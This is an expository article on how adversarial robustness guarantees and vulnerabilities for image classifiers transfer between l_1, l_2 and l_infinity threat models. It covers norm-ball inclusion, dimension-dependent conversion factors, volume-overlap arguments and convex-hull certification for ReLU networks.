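# How adversarial robustness results transfer between l_p norm threat models

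## What an l_p threat model is and what it means for a result to transfer

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if its output stays the same when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. Most research on adversarial robustness concerns image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues first noticed that a change to an image too slight for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel it, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) recount in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

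Calling a change "slight" requires a way to measure its size. The field mostly uses l_p norms, a family of ways to measure the length of a vector, and a robustness result is normally stated for one norm and one maximum length. A claim about l_infinity perturbations of size 8/255 and a claim about l_2 perturbations of size 0.5 concern different sets of altered images, and relating the two claims takes some work. How much of a result transfers from one norm to another depends on the kind of result, the pair of norms and, often heavily, the dimension of the input.

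### Norms, balls and robust accuracy

A classifier takes an image as a vector x of d numbers. A greyscale digit from the MNIST dataset has d = 784. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072, because each of its 32 by 32 pixels has red, green and blue values. An ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. Researchers usually scale every value to between 0 (off) and 1 (full intensity). The classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the classifier labels incorrectly, where δ is a perturbation of permitted size.

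The l_p norm of the perturbation is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + |δ_2|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

The l_1 norm of a perturbation δ is the sum of the absolute changes to the input's entries, and the l_2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. As p grows, the norm depends more on the largest change, and the l_infinity norm is the size of that change alone. The l_0 "norm" is the number of entries that change, which is not a true norm because doubling δ does not double the count. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels instead of entries, where a pixel has changed if any of its three colour values has.

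An l_p threat model lets the adversary add any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, and no other. The set of these perturbations is the l_p ball of radius ε. The norms are convenient approximations of human perception, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none matches it perfectly.

In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) write r_p(x) for the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label of a correctly classified input x. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.3 is a vulnerability result, and it shows that r_p(x) is at most 0.3. A proof that no perturbation shorter than 0.1 changes the label is a robustness guarantee. It shows that r_p(x) is at least 0.1, and 0.1 is then called a certified radius.

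Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the ball. Computing it exactly for l_p balls is NP-hard even with single-layer networks, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used leaderboard of robust models. Attacks give an upper bound, because a stronger attack might break more inputs, and certificates give a lower bound that is often loose. The leaderboard lists only the attack-based figures, which its creators consider much tighter.

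### Three perturbations of one patch

Take a patch of 3 by 3 grey pixels, all at 0.5, and a linear detector that multiplies the centre pixel by 4, the four edge pixels by 2 and the four corner pixels by 1, then adds up the results. An adversary wants to push that total up as far as possible. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give the best move against a linear function in each norm. Under an l_infinity limit the adversary shifts every entry by the full ε, in the direction of the sign of its weight. Under an l_2 limit the shifts are proportional to the weights, and under an l_1 limit the whole budget goes on the entry with the largest weight. For the patch this gives:

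| Limit | Centre | Each edge | Each corner | l_1 length | l_2 length | l_infinity length | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1, radius 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| l_2, radius 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| l_infinity, radius 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

All three perturbations have the same Euclidean length, but the l_1 perturbation looks like one bright dot, the l_2 perturbation like a soft blob and the l_infinity perturbation like a uniform lightening. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform l_p and Gaussian noise*, found the same pattern when they computed adversarial perturbations for VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. The perturbations were concentrated on a few pixels as p approached 1 and spread over all of them as p grew.

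Pixel values in an image must stay between 0 and 1, so the adversary can use only the part of the ball within those limits. This hardly matters at small radii. With an l_1 radius of 12, however, the adversary cannot put the whole budget on one entry, because no entry can move by more than 1. For an image with random pixel values, Croce and Hein calculate that the best move at radius ε changes more than 2ε entries on average, which is more than 24 here.

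### Hölder's inequality and the distance to a boundary

The last column of the table is the radius times a property of the weights: 0.3 × 4, then 0.3 × 6, then 0.1 × 16. Those multipliers are the largest weight, the Euclidean length of the weights and their sum. Hölder's inequality is the general statement. For any weights w and perturbation δ,

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_{p*} ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1.

The exponent p* is the dual exponent of p. The exponents 1 and infinity are dual to each other, and 2 is its own dual. For p = infinity, the bound holds because |w·δ| is at most the sum of |w_i||δ_i|, which is at most the largest |δ_i| times the sum of the |w_i|. Some perturbation always attains equality (the table shows one for each norm), so the bound is exact for linear functions.

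This gives the distance from an input to a flat decision boundary. Suppose a classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and decides by the sign. To change the decision, the adversary must move the score by |f(x)|, so the shortest l_p perturbation that reaches the boundary has length

r_p(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_{p*}.

Franceschi and colleagues prove the formula for every p from 1 to infinity, partly with the geometric argument that a growing cube around x first touches the boundary at a corner. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under l_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses Hölder's inequality directly to find the same distance.

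With three coordinates the arithmetic is easy to follow. Let w = (6, 3, −2) and take an input whose score is 0.66.

- In l_infinity the relevant length of w is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, so the distance is 0.66/11 = 0.06. The perturbation is (−0.06, −0.06, +0.06).
- In l_2 the length of w is √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7, and the distance is about 0.094. The perturbation is roughly (−0.081, −0.040, +0.027).
- In l_1 only the largest weight counts, which is 6, so the distance is 0.11 and the perturbation is (−0.11, 0, 0).

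So the same input has three different distances to the same classifier's boundary, all equally correct. How much they differ depends on the weights. If w were (7, 0, 0), only the first coordinate would matter, and all three distances would be 0.094.

### Which way guarantees and vulnerabilities travel

Suppose a set of perturbations A lies inside a larger set B. **A guarantee for B is also a guarantee for A**, because it covers every perturbation in B and therefore every perturbation in A. **A vulnerability in A is also a vulnerability in B**, because any perturbation in A that changes the label also belongs to B. Both facts hold for any classifier. They also hold when pixel values are limited to a fixed range, because applying the same limit to A and B leaves A inside B.

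The three-coordinate classifier shows how much precision this loses. No single coordinate can change by more than the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so the l_1 ball of any radius lies inside the l_infinity ball of the same radius. No perturbation shorter than 0.06 in l_infinity flips the decision, so none shorter than 0.06 in l_1 does either. This guarantee is correct, but it is almost half less than the true l_1 distance of 0.11. In the other direction, the l_1 perturbation of length 0.11 proves a vulnerability in the l_infinity ball of radius 0.11, although a radius of 0.06 is enough.

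The l_1 guarantee carries over to l_infinity at a smaller radius. A perturbation that changes all three coordinates by r has l_1 length 3r, so safety below 0.11 in l_1 guarantees safety in l_infinity only below 0.11/3, or about 0.037. The divisor is the number of coordinates, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. This conversion factor is the main reason dimension matters when converting a guarantee from one norm to another.

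If neither set contains the other, the rule gives nothing until somebody changes a radius.

### The usual radii are conventions

On CIFAR-10, most papers use an l_infinity radius of 8/255, an l_2 radius of 0.5 and an l_1 radius of 12. Image files store each colour value in steps of 1/255, so the l_infinity limit lets every value change by up to eight steps. The l_2 limit lets one value change by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each. The l_1 limit lets twelve values change from minimum to maximum, or every value by about one step.

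These radii are conventions, not values derived from a theory of perception. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues took 8/255 and 0.5 from the existing literature, reasoning that perturbations this small should not change the true label, and *Mind the Box* followed earlier work in using 12. Other papers use different radii. *S2O* (2026) evaluates CIFAR-10 models with an l_infinity radius of 2/255 in one setting and an l_2 radius of 1.5 in another. There is even less agreement on larger images. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) sets the l_1 radius to 75 for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 for ImageNet itself.

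The choice of radius affects conclusions. Scionis and colleagues call evaluation at a single radius arbitrary and plot robust accuracy against ε instead. When they moved the l_2 radius away from its reference value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the ranking. A defence that beats another at 0.5 may therefore not beat it at a different radius.

At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, no ball contains another. Changing one colour value by 0.5 stays within the l_1 and l_2 limits but is about 16 times the l_infinity limit of 8/255. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the l_infinity limit, but the change has an l_2 length of about 1.7 and an l_1 length of about 96, both over their limits. Croce and Hein (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* that if one ball contained the others, defending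 against that one would be enough to defend against them all.

### Three meanings of transfer

"Transfer" already has a settled meaning in this field. Carlini and Wagner use "transferability" for the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. People also use "transfer" for at least three things when the model stays fixed and the norm changes.

**Logical implication at a converted radius** applies the direction rule. If the radius is shrunk or enlarged until one ball sits inside the other, the result follows for every classifier. However, the converted radius can easily be too small or too large to be useful.

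A proof technique can be reused for other norms even when the original theorem does not cover them. Earlier work had shown for l_2 that random noise in d dimensions must be about √d times longer than the worst-case perturbation before it changes a linear classifier's decision. Franceschi and colleagues used a similar method for noise drawn uniformly from any l_p ball and obtained a ratio of the order of d^(1/p) ‖w‖_{p*}/‖w‖_2, where w is the classifier's weight vector. This ratio is again √d at p = 2. At p = infinity, it is 1 if the classifier uses only one coordinate, so random and worst-case noise need the same size up to a constant factor. The l_2 theorem does not imply the general one, which concerns different noise and needed its own proof. Certificates can also reuse a method across norms. One theorem that Croce and Hein use in their 2019 paper certifies networks built from piecewise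 linear units in any norm with p ≥ 1, but it requires computing new distances for each p.

One kind of transfer is measured robustness in a norm the model was not trained for. Adversarial training uses inputs perturbed to maximise the loss within a chosen threat model. Croce and Hein (2022) report a small network trained this way on CIFAR-10 against l_infinity perturbations. At the usual radii, its robust accuracy was 48.1% in l_infinity, 59.8% in l_2 and 7.7% in l_1. *Auto-ART* (2026) also finds that l_1 is the weak point of l_infinity-trained models.

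Measurements like these don't test the logical implication, because they use much larger balls, for which geometry alone can't predict whether the network is robust. The largest l_1 or l_2 ball inside the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255 also has radius 8/255, roughly 0.03. The network held up well in the l_2 test, which used 16 times that radius, but mostly failed in the l_1 test, which used about 380 times that radius.

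## Which perturbation balls contain one another

A robustness guarantee on a ball in one norm transfers to the largest ball in another norm that fits inside it, and a vulnerability transfers to the smallest ball in the other norm that contains it. Two inequalities between the norms give the radii of both balls.

### Spikes and flat vectors

Let p ≤ r, where r may be infinity (and 1/r then counts as 0). Every vector x with d entries satisfies

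‖x‖_r ≤ ‖x‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/r) ‖x‖_r.

To prove the left-hand inequality, we can assume ‖x‖_p = 1, since rescaling x rescales both sides equally. The p-th powers of the entries' absolute values then add up to 1, so no entry is larger than 1 in absolute value. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power can't make it bigger, so |x_i|^r ≤ |x_i|^p for every entry. The r-th powers therefore add up to at most 1, which gives ‖x‖_r ≤ 1. If r is infinity, ‖x‖_r is the largest absolute value of any entry, which is also at most 1. When p is smaller than r, equality requires a vector with one entry of size 1 and zeros everywhere else, which we call a spike.

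The right-hand inequality follows from Hölder's inequality. Apply it to the list of p-th powers |x_i|^p and a list of d ones, with exponent r/p for the powers. The dual exponent is r/(r − p), and in that norm the list of ones has length d^(1 − p/r). This gives

|x_1|^p + … + |x_d|^p ≤ d^(1 − p/r) (|x_1|^r + … + |x_d|^r)^(p/r),

and taking the p-th root of both sides finishes the proof. With r = infinity there is a shortcut, because each of the d terms on the left is at most the p-th power of the largest entry. Equality holds when all entries have the same size, whatever their signs. Call that a flat vector.

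On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with a single nonzero entry of 0.5 has length 0.5 in every l_p norm. A perturbation with all 3,072 entries equal to 0.5 also has l_infinity length 0.5, but its l_2 length is 27.7 and its l_1 length is 1,536. Every perturbation whose largest entry in absolute value is 0.5 has l_2 and l_1 lengths within these ranges.

### The conversion factor

The conversion factor from l_p to l_r is the largest l_r length that a vector of l_p length 1 can have (in the language of linear maps, the operator norm of the identity). By the two inequalities it equals max(1, d^(1/r − 1/p)). For the three common norms:

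| Perturbation has l_p length 1 | Largest l_1 length | Largest l_2 length | Largest l_infinity length |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 2 | √d | 1 | 1 |
| p = infinity | d | √d | 1 |

A guarantee at l_r radius ε implies a guarantee at l_p radius ε divided by the factor in row p and column r, because every perturbation in that l_p ball has l_r length at most ε. If a perturbation of l_p length ε changes the label, the classifier is also vulnerable at l_r radius ε times the same factor, because the perturbation's l_r length is at most that radius.

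These factors are the best possible without knowing more about the classifier. If a linear classifier gives every entry the same weight, its l_2 distance to the boundary is exactly √d times its l_infinity distance, so dividing an l_2 guarantee by √d gives the true l_infinity distance. If a linear classifier uses only one entry, the distance is the same in every norm, so the factors of 1 in the table are exact.

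### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in numbers

With the usual CIFAR-10 radii, and the same radii on ImageNet to isolate the effect of dimension, the conversions come out as follows.

| Conversion | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| l_2 ball needed to contain the l_infinity ball of 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| l_1 ball needed to contain the l_infinity ball of 8/255 | 96.4 | 4,722 |
| l_infinity guarantee from an l_2 guarantee of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
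| l_2 guarantee from an l_1 guarantee of 12 | 0.22 | 0.031 |
| l_infinity guarantee from an l_1 guarantee of 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.02/255 |

Some of these guarantees have no practical use, because any edit to an ordinary image file changes some value by at least 1/255. An l_infinity guarantee of 0.33/255 therefore covers no edited file. The CIFAR-10 figure in the last row, 12/3,072 or 1/256, is also slightly too small to cover any edit.

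The ImageNet column makes l_2 guarantees look a little too weak, though, because the loss grows as a result of holding the l_2 radius fixed while the image gets larger. If a 32 by 32 image is enlarged to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block, and the perturbation is enlarged in the same way, the perturbation's l_infinity length stays the same, its l_2 length grows by a factor of 7 and its l_1 length by a factor of 49. An l_2 radius of 0.5 on the small image therefore corresponds to 3.5 on the large one, and a guarantee of 3.5 on ImageNet again converts to 2.3/255. The norm inequalities don't show whether a classifier can achieve a guarantee seven times larger on a larger image.

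In the other direction dimension costs nothing: an l_infinity guarantee of 8/255 still gives 8/255 in l_2 and l_1 on ImageNet.

A transferred vulnerability result can also be uninformative. An l_2 attack of length 0.5 proves a vulnerability at l_infinity radius 0.5, but no useful classifier could be robust at that radius, because the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Someone who has an actual adversarial example can measure its length in the other norm instead of relying on the worst-case factor. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with l_2 perturbations of average length 0.83. The average l_infinity length of these perturbations was 0.075, about eleven times smaller than the worst case. A robustness guarantee still needs the worst-case factor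 because it must cover perturbations that nobody has found.

### When neither ball contains the other

Spikes and flat vectors also show exactly when two balls nest. Let p be smaller than r. The l_p ball of radius ε_p contains a spike of height ε_p, so it fits inside the l_r ball only if ε_p ≤ ε_r, and the left-hand inequality shows that this is enough. The l_r ball of radius ε_r contains a flat vector of l_p length d^(1/p − 1/r) ε_r, so it fits inside the l_p ball only if ε_p is at least that large. Neither ball contains the other precisely when

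ε_r < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/r) ε_r.

Croce and Hein (2019) impose this condition on every pair of norms before they try to certify robustness in all of them. The usual CIFAR-10 radii satisfy it for all three pairs:

- For l_1 and l_2, the l_1 radius of 12 lies between 0.5 and 27.7.
- For l_2 and l_infinity, the l_2 radius of 0.5 lies between 0.031 and 1.74.
- For l_1 and l_infinity, the l_1 radius of 12 lies between 0.031 and 96.4, an upper limit that Croce and Hein (2022) also calculate.

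All of these radii satisfy the condition by a wide margin. The smaller radii in the 2019 paper (2, 0.1 and 2/255 on CIFAR-10) also satisfy it, as do its MNIST radii of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. On ImageNet, the range of radii that satisfy it is so wide that only an unusual choice would make one ball contain another. With an l_infinity radius of 8/255, neither ball contains the other for any l_1 radius from 0.031 up to 4,722, including the 40 that Scionis and colleagues use.

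At these radii, a guarantee in one norm carries over to another only at the smaller, converted radius. Guarantees in two norms together give a stronger guarantee than either alone.

### What pixel limits add

The inequalities so far allow δ to be any vector, but a pixel value between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1. Squaring a number of size at most 1 can't enlarge it, and each non-zero entry adds at most 1 to the l_1 norm and exactly 1 to the l_0 count. Hence

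‖δ‖_2² ≤ ‖δ‖_1 ≤ ‖δ‖_0.

Pixel limits greatly reduce the l_2 radius needed to contain an l_1 ball of large radius. Without them, the l_1 ball of radius 12 includes a perturbation that changes a single entry by 12, so the l_2 ball around it must also have radius 12. With pixels limited to [0, 1], the perturbation with the largest l_2 norm changes twelve entries from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and its l_2 norm is √12, or about 3.46. **An l_2 guarantee at radius √12 therefore covers l_1 radius 12.** Likewise, a successful l_1 attack of length 12 proves a vulnerability at l_2 radius √12, whereas the general inequality ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_1 would prove one only at radius 12.

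The same guarantee also covers every change to any 12 entries, the number in four full-colour pixels. The l_0 threat model doesn't limit how far an entry can move, so without limits on pixel values, no l_2 guarantee, however large, would cover every change to even one entry.

The general form needs one line of algebra. For p ≤ r and finite r, split each r-th power into two factors:

|δ_1|^r + … + |δ_d|^r = |δ_1|^(r − p) |δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^(r − p) |δ_d|^p ≤ ‖δ‖_∞^(r − p) ‖δ‖_p^p.

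Taking the r-th root gives

‖δ‖_r ≤ ‖δ‖_∞^(1 − p/r) ‖δ‖_p^(p/r),

with equality when all the non-zero entries have the same size. If no entry can move by more than 1, then ‖δ‖_r ≤ ‖δ‖_p^(p/r), and a guarantee at l_r radius ε covers l_p radius ε^(r/p). For p = 1 and r = 2 this is ε², which takes 3.46 to 12.

The bound can be tightened further for some images. In a uniformly mid-grey image, no value can change by more than 0.5, so ‖δ‖_2² ≤ 0.5‖δ‖_1 and an l_2 guarantee of radius √6, about 2.45, covers l_1 radius 12. In an image of pure black and white pixels, values can change by up to 1, so the bound does not tighten.

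The sharpening doesn't help below radius 1, where ε² is smaller than ε, so an l_2 guarantee of 0.5 still covers only l_1 radius 0.5. At the l_2 radius of 1.5 that *S2O* uses, it modestly increases the covered l_1 radius, from 1.5 to 2.25. Pixel limits also don't reduce the loss of √d from l_2 to l_infinity at ordinary radii. That loss comes from flat vectors, whose entries are tiny, and every pixel can move by 8/255 in at least one direction.

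The usual CIFAR-10 balls still do not nest when colour values are restricted to their valid range. Every colour value can move by 0.5 in at least one direction, which exceeds the l_infinity radius, so neither the l_1 ball nor the l_2 ball fits inside the l_infinity ball. Moving two values by 0.5 exceeds the l_2 radius with an l_1 norm of only 1, so the l_1 ball does not fit inside the l_2 ball either. Small changes of equal size to every colour value rule out the opposite inclusions around every image.

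### The argument from shared volume

A single point outside is enough to stop one ball from containing another, so another way to compare two balls is by how much volume they share. Araujo and colleagues use this comparison to conclude that a defence against all l_infinity perturbations is unlikely to work against l_2 attacks, because the two balls barely overlap in high dimension. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) contains the same theorem and concludes that a defence against either kind of perturbation is unlikely to work against the other.

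In each dimension d, the theorem compares an l_infinity ball with the l_2 ball of equal volume. On CIFAR-10, an l_infinity radius of 0.03 corresponds to an l_2 radius of 0.8. As d grows, the fraction of their volume that the two balls share tends to zero.

If we rescale so that the l_infinity radius is 1, the l_infinity ball is the cube of points whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The l_2 ball of equal volume has a squared radius of about 2d/(πe), or 0.234d. For a random point in the cube, the square of each entry averages 1/3, so the squared length is close to 0.333d. The point lies in the l_2 ball only if its squared length, a sum of d independent terms, is about 30% below average. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely such sums are to fall far from their average, bounds this probability by roughly exp(−0.0098d).

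In two dimensions, a circle and a square of equal area share about 91% of it. For CIFAR-10 the bound is around 10^−13, and for ImageNet around 10^−642. (Araujo and colleagues print much smaller figures, such as 10^−578 for CIFAR-10. These don't follow from their own bound, but 10^−13 is quite small enough for their purpose.)

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on how the balls are matched. *A note on critical intersections of classical and Schatten p-balls* (Sonnleitner and Thäle, 2023) describes how the shared volume changes when one ball is enlarged. If the l_2 ball is enlarged, the shared fraction tends to 0 below a fixed enlargement factor and to 1 above it as the dimension d grows, by an earlier theorem of Schechtman and Schmuckenschläger cited there. From the averages above, that factor is √(πe/6), or 1.19. If the l_infinity ball is enlarged, Sonnleitner and Thäle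 prove that no fixed factor is enough. The threshold is then about 0.68√(log d), which is only 1.9 for CIFAR-10.

The overlap goes from nearly nothing to nearly everything when one radius rises by a fifth or the other doubles. At the conventional radii of 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_infinity, which were not chosen to give the balls equal volume, a random point of the l_2 ball has roughly a one in five chance of lying in the l_infinity ball, far higher than 10^−13.

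The more serious problem is that the theoretical conclusion, as Araujo and colleagues state it, assumes that adversarial examples are uniformly distributed, while an attack looks for the worst point in the ball.

A robustness guarantee for an l_2 ball can cover nearly all of an l_infinity ball's volume and still miss the perturbations an attacker would choose. On CIFAR-10, an l_2 ball of radius 1 contains all but about one ten-millionth of the l_infinity ball of radius 0.03. However, the corners of the l_infinity ball have l_2 length 1.66, and the best l_infinity attack on a linear classifier with no zero weights is always a corner. If the classifier weights all entries equally and its boundary lies just beyond l_2 distance 1, an l_infinity perturbation of about 0.018 is enough to cross it.

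A tiny overlap between two balls also doesn't show whether robustness transfers from one to the other. Two classifiers could each depend on a single colour value that starts at 0, with the first changing its answer when the value rises by more than 0.1 and the second when it rises by more than 0.9. Both are perfectly robust at l_infinity radius 0.03. At l_2 radius 0.8, the first is vulnerable and the second is perfectly robust, even though the volume shared by the two balls is the same for both classifiers.

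Croce and Hein (2019) attacked normally trained networks on four datasets and checked whether the l_1 and l_2 adversarial examples also lay inside the l_infinity ball. At their CIFAR-10 radii, the l_infinity ball contains about 98% of the l_1 ball's volume and about 96% of the l_2 ball's, ignoring pixel limits. Yet it contained none of the l_1 adversarial examples and only 16% of the l_2 ones.

Araujo and colleagues also ran attacks, to argue that real adversarial examples are no easier to defend against than random ones would be. After l_infinity adversarial training, the average l_infinity length of l_2 adversarial examples rose from 0.075 to 0.200, while their l_2 length stayed at 0.83. The examples therefore lay further outside the l_infinity ball used in training, which is good evidence that such training leaves a network vulnerable to some l_2 perturbations. They also call the l_2 robustness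 of such a network "almost null", but this is inconsistent with their own accuracy figures. Under the l_2 attack, the undefended network classified 0% of images correctly, the l_infinity-trained network 37% and the l_2-trained network 52%. L_infinity training thus recovered most of the accuracy that l_2 training did, even though the two balls share almost no volume at those radii.

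## Robustness in two norms at once and what it gives in between

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier provably withstands every l_1 perturbation of radius 12 and every l_infinity perturbation of radius 8/255. Croce and Hein (2019) worked out exactly how much robustness this guarantees in l_2 and every other norm between l_1 and l_infinity. The guaranteed radius is several times larger if the classifier is affine, meaning that each class score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

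The l_infinity guarantee alone gives an l_2 radius of 0.031, and the l_1 guarantee alone gives 0.217, so 0.217 is the baseline for measuring any gain from combining them.

### Any classifier: the union of the balls

For an arbitrary classifier, the two guarantees cover the union of the two balls. The l_p radius they guarantee is the smallest l_p norm of any perturbation outside that union.

Let δ be a perturbation outside both balls, and let m be the size of its largest entry. Then m is greater than ε_∞, and the sizes of the other d − 1 entries add up to at least ε_1 − m. For a given sum, the p-th powers are smallest when those entries are all equal, so for m up to ε_1

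‖δ‖_p^p ≥ m^p + (ε_1 − m)^p / (d − 1)^(p − 1).

The right-hand side grows with m whenever m is larger than ε_1/d. Since neither ball contains the other, ε_∞ is already larger than ε_1/d, and the smallest value comes at m = ε_∞. (If m is above ε_1, δ is longer than ε_1, which is the value the bound reaches at m = ε_1.) The guaranteed radius is therefore

(ε_∞^p + (ε_1 − ε_∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p − 1))^(1/p).

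On CIFAR-10, the smallest perturbation in l_2 that leaves both balls changes one colour value by 8/255 and the other 3,071 by just under 1/255 each. Its length is 0.218, compared with a radius of 0.217 before the guarantees were combined. The gain is tiny because a vector whose entries are all about 1/255 already reaches the edge of the l_1 ball, and increasing one entry hardly lengthens it.

No better general bound exists. Consider a classifier that changes its answer exactly when the perturbation's l_1 length exceeds 12 and its largest entry exceeds 8/255. It satisfies both guarantees but can fail at l_2 distances just above 0.218. A neural network with piecewise linear units can compute this rule, so the bound can't be improved for such networks either.

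### Affine classifiers: the convex hull

The convex hull of the two balls is the set of all weighted averages of points in their union. An affine classifier's scores at a weighted average of two inputs are the same weighted average of its scores at those inputs. So if the correct class has the highest score at both inputs, it also has the highest score everywhere on the line segment between them.

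For example, the short perturbation outside the union that raises every value is the midpoint between two perturbations inside the union. One raises all values by about 2/255 and lies in the l_infinity ball, and the other raises a single value by about 14/255 and lies in the l_1 ball. An affine classifier that withstands both must also withstand their midpoint, but a classifier with a curved boundary can withstand both and still misclassify the midpoint.

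Croce and Hein prove that the largest l_p ball inside the hull has radius

ε_1 / (ε_1/ε_∞ − α + α^(p*))^(1/p*),

where α is the fractional part of ε_1/ε_∞ and p* is the dual exponent of p. Their proof works out which hyperplanes can contain a face of the hull and applies Hölder's inequality to each. A shorter argument starts from the classifier.

If a flat decision boundary has weights w, scaled so that the correct class leads by exactly 1 at the input, its distance from the input is 1/‖w‖_∞ in l_1, 1/‖w‖_1 in l_infinity and 1/‖w‖_{p*} in l_p. The two guarantees therefore mean that no single weight is larger than 1/ε_1 in size and that the sizes add up to at most 1/ε_∞. The worst classifier for l_p is the one with the largest ‖w‖_{p*} within those limits. Moving weight from a small entry to a larger one increases this norm, so the worst classifier has as many entries as possible at the maximum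 of 1/ε_1. The limit on the sum allows ε_1/ε_∞ of them. If that isn't a whole number, one more entry takes the remainder, α/ε_1, and all the others are zero. Substituting this w into 1/‖w‖_{p*} gives the theorem.

At the CIFAR-10 radii, ε_1/ε_∞ is 382.5. The worst classifier gives equal weight to 382 colour values, half that weight to one more, and ignores the other 2,689. The shortest l_2 perturbation that reaches its boundary has length 0.614 and changes each of the 382 values by about 8/255.

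By the same argument, d doesn't appear in the formula, because a larger image only adds values that the worst classifier ignores. When ε_1/ε_∞ is a whole number, the shortest perturbation has ε_1/ε_∞ entries of size ε_∞, so its l_2 length is √(ε_1/ε_∞) × ε_∞ = √(ε_1 ε_∞). For general p, the radius is ε_1^(1/p) ε_∞^(1 − 1/p). If the ratio isn't a whole number, the exact radius is very slightly larger.

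A perturbation δ lies in the hull exactly when its k largest entries in absolute value sum to at most ε_1, where k = ε_1/ε_∞. This sum is a norm, and *A Note on the Hausdorff Distance between Norm Balls* (2022) gives its dual as the larger of ‖w‖_1/k and ‖w‖_∞. The test follows because the two limits on the weights are together equivalent to this dual norm being at most 1/ε_1. With radii of 12 and 0.03, k is 400, and an affine classifier with both guarantees withstands every perturbation whose 400 largest absolute changes sum to at most 12.

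The table compares the guaranteed radii for ε_1 = 12 and ε_∞ = 8/255.

| Source of the guarantee | l_1.5, CIFAR-10 | l_2, CIFAR-10 | l_3, CIFAR-10 | l_2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two single-norm conversions | 0.825 | 0.217 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Union | 0.827 | 0.218 | 0.060 | 0.044 |
| Convex hull | 1.65 | 0.614 | 0.228 | 0.614 |

An affine classifier that is robust at the usual CIFAR-10 radii in l_1 and l_infinity is also guaranteed to be robust at the usual l_2 radius of 0.5. For other classifiers, robustness in those two norms guarantees l_2 robustness only up to a radius below 0.25.

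The hull's advantage in l_2 is greatest when ε_1/ε_∞ equals √d. Croce and Hein calculate that the hull radius is then about d^(1/4)/√2 times the union radius, a factor of 3.8 on MNIST and 5.3 on CIFAR-10. The usual CIFAR-10 radii have a ratio of 382.5, much larger than √d ≈ 55, so the hull radius is only 2.8 times the union radius. On ImageNet √d is 388, so the same two radii give nearly the greatest advantage, a factor of 14.

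### ReLU networks are affine in pieces

Many neural networks are piecewise affine. A ReLU, the most common type of unit, outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the whole network computes one affine function. The input space therefore splits into flat-sided regions, each with a different affine function. Running the network once on an image shows which units have positive input, which is enough to calculate the affine function for the image's region and the hyperplanes that bound it.

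The formula for flat boundaries gives the distance from the image to each hyperplane. The region distance is the distance to the nearest hyperplane at which some unit would switch. The decision distance is the distance to the nearest hyperplane at which another class's score would equal the predicted class's, if the region's affine function applied everywhere. A correctly classified image is safe up to the smaller of the two, because within that distance the network remains affine and no other class scores higher than the correct one.

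Croce and Hein compute this smaller distance in l_1 and in l_infinity, calling it ρ_1 and ρ_∞ respectively. No region-boundary or decision hyperplane enters the l_1 ball of radius ρ_1 or the l_infinity ball of radius ρ_∞. Both balls are centred on the image, so they lie on the same side of every hyperplane, and so does their convex hull. The network is therefore affine on the hull and predicts the same class throughout it. Replacing ε_1 and ε_∞ with ρ_1 and ρ_∞ in the hull formula then gives a certified radius for every p between 1 and infinity.

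The hull radius requires more than two ordinary robustness guarantees. A network's prediction may stay the same throughout both balls even if its units switch many times inside them. In that case, the guarantees establish only the union radius. To claim the hull radius, one must also show that the image's affine region contains both balls.

Computing the region and decision distances directly in a particular norm, such as l_2, always gives a certified radius at least as large as the one from the hull formula. The theorem is more useful as a guide to training than as a certificate, since it shows that enlarging the distances in two norms is enough to enlarge them in all the norms between.

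### MMR-Universal

Croce and Hein built a training method on this idea and called it MMR-Universal, after an earlier single-norm method, the maximum margin regularizer. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for every nearby hyperplane. A hyperplane at l_1 distance D_1 and l_infinity distance D_∞ from a training image costs

λ_1 max(0, 1 − D_1/γ_1) + λ_∞ max(0, 1 − D_∞/γ_∞).

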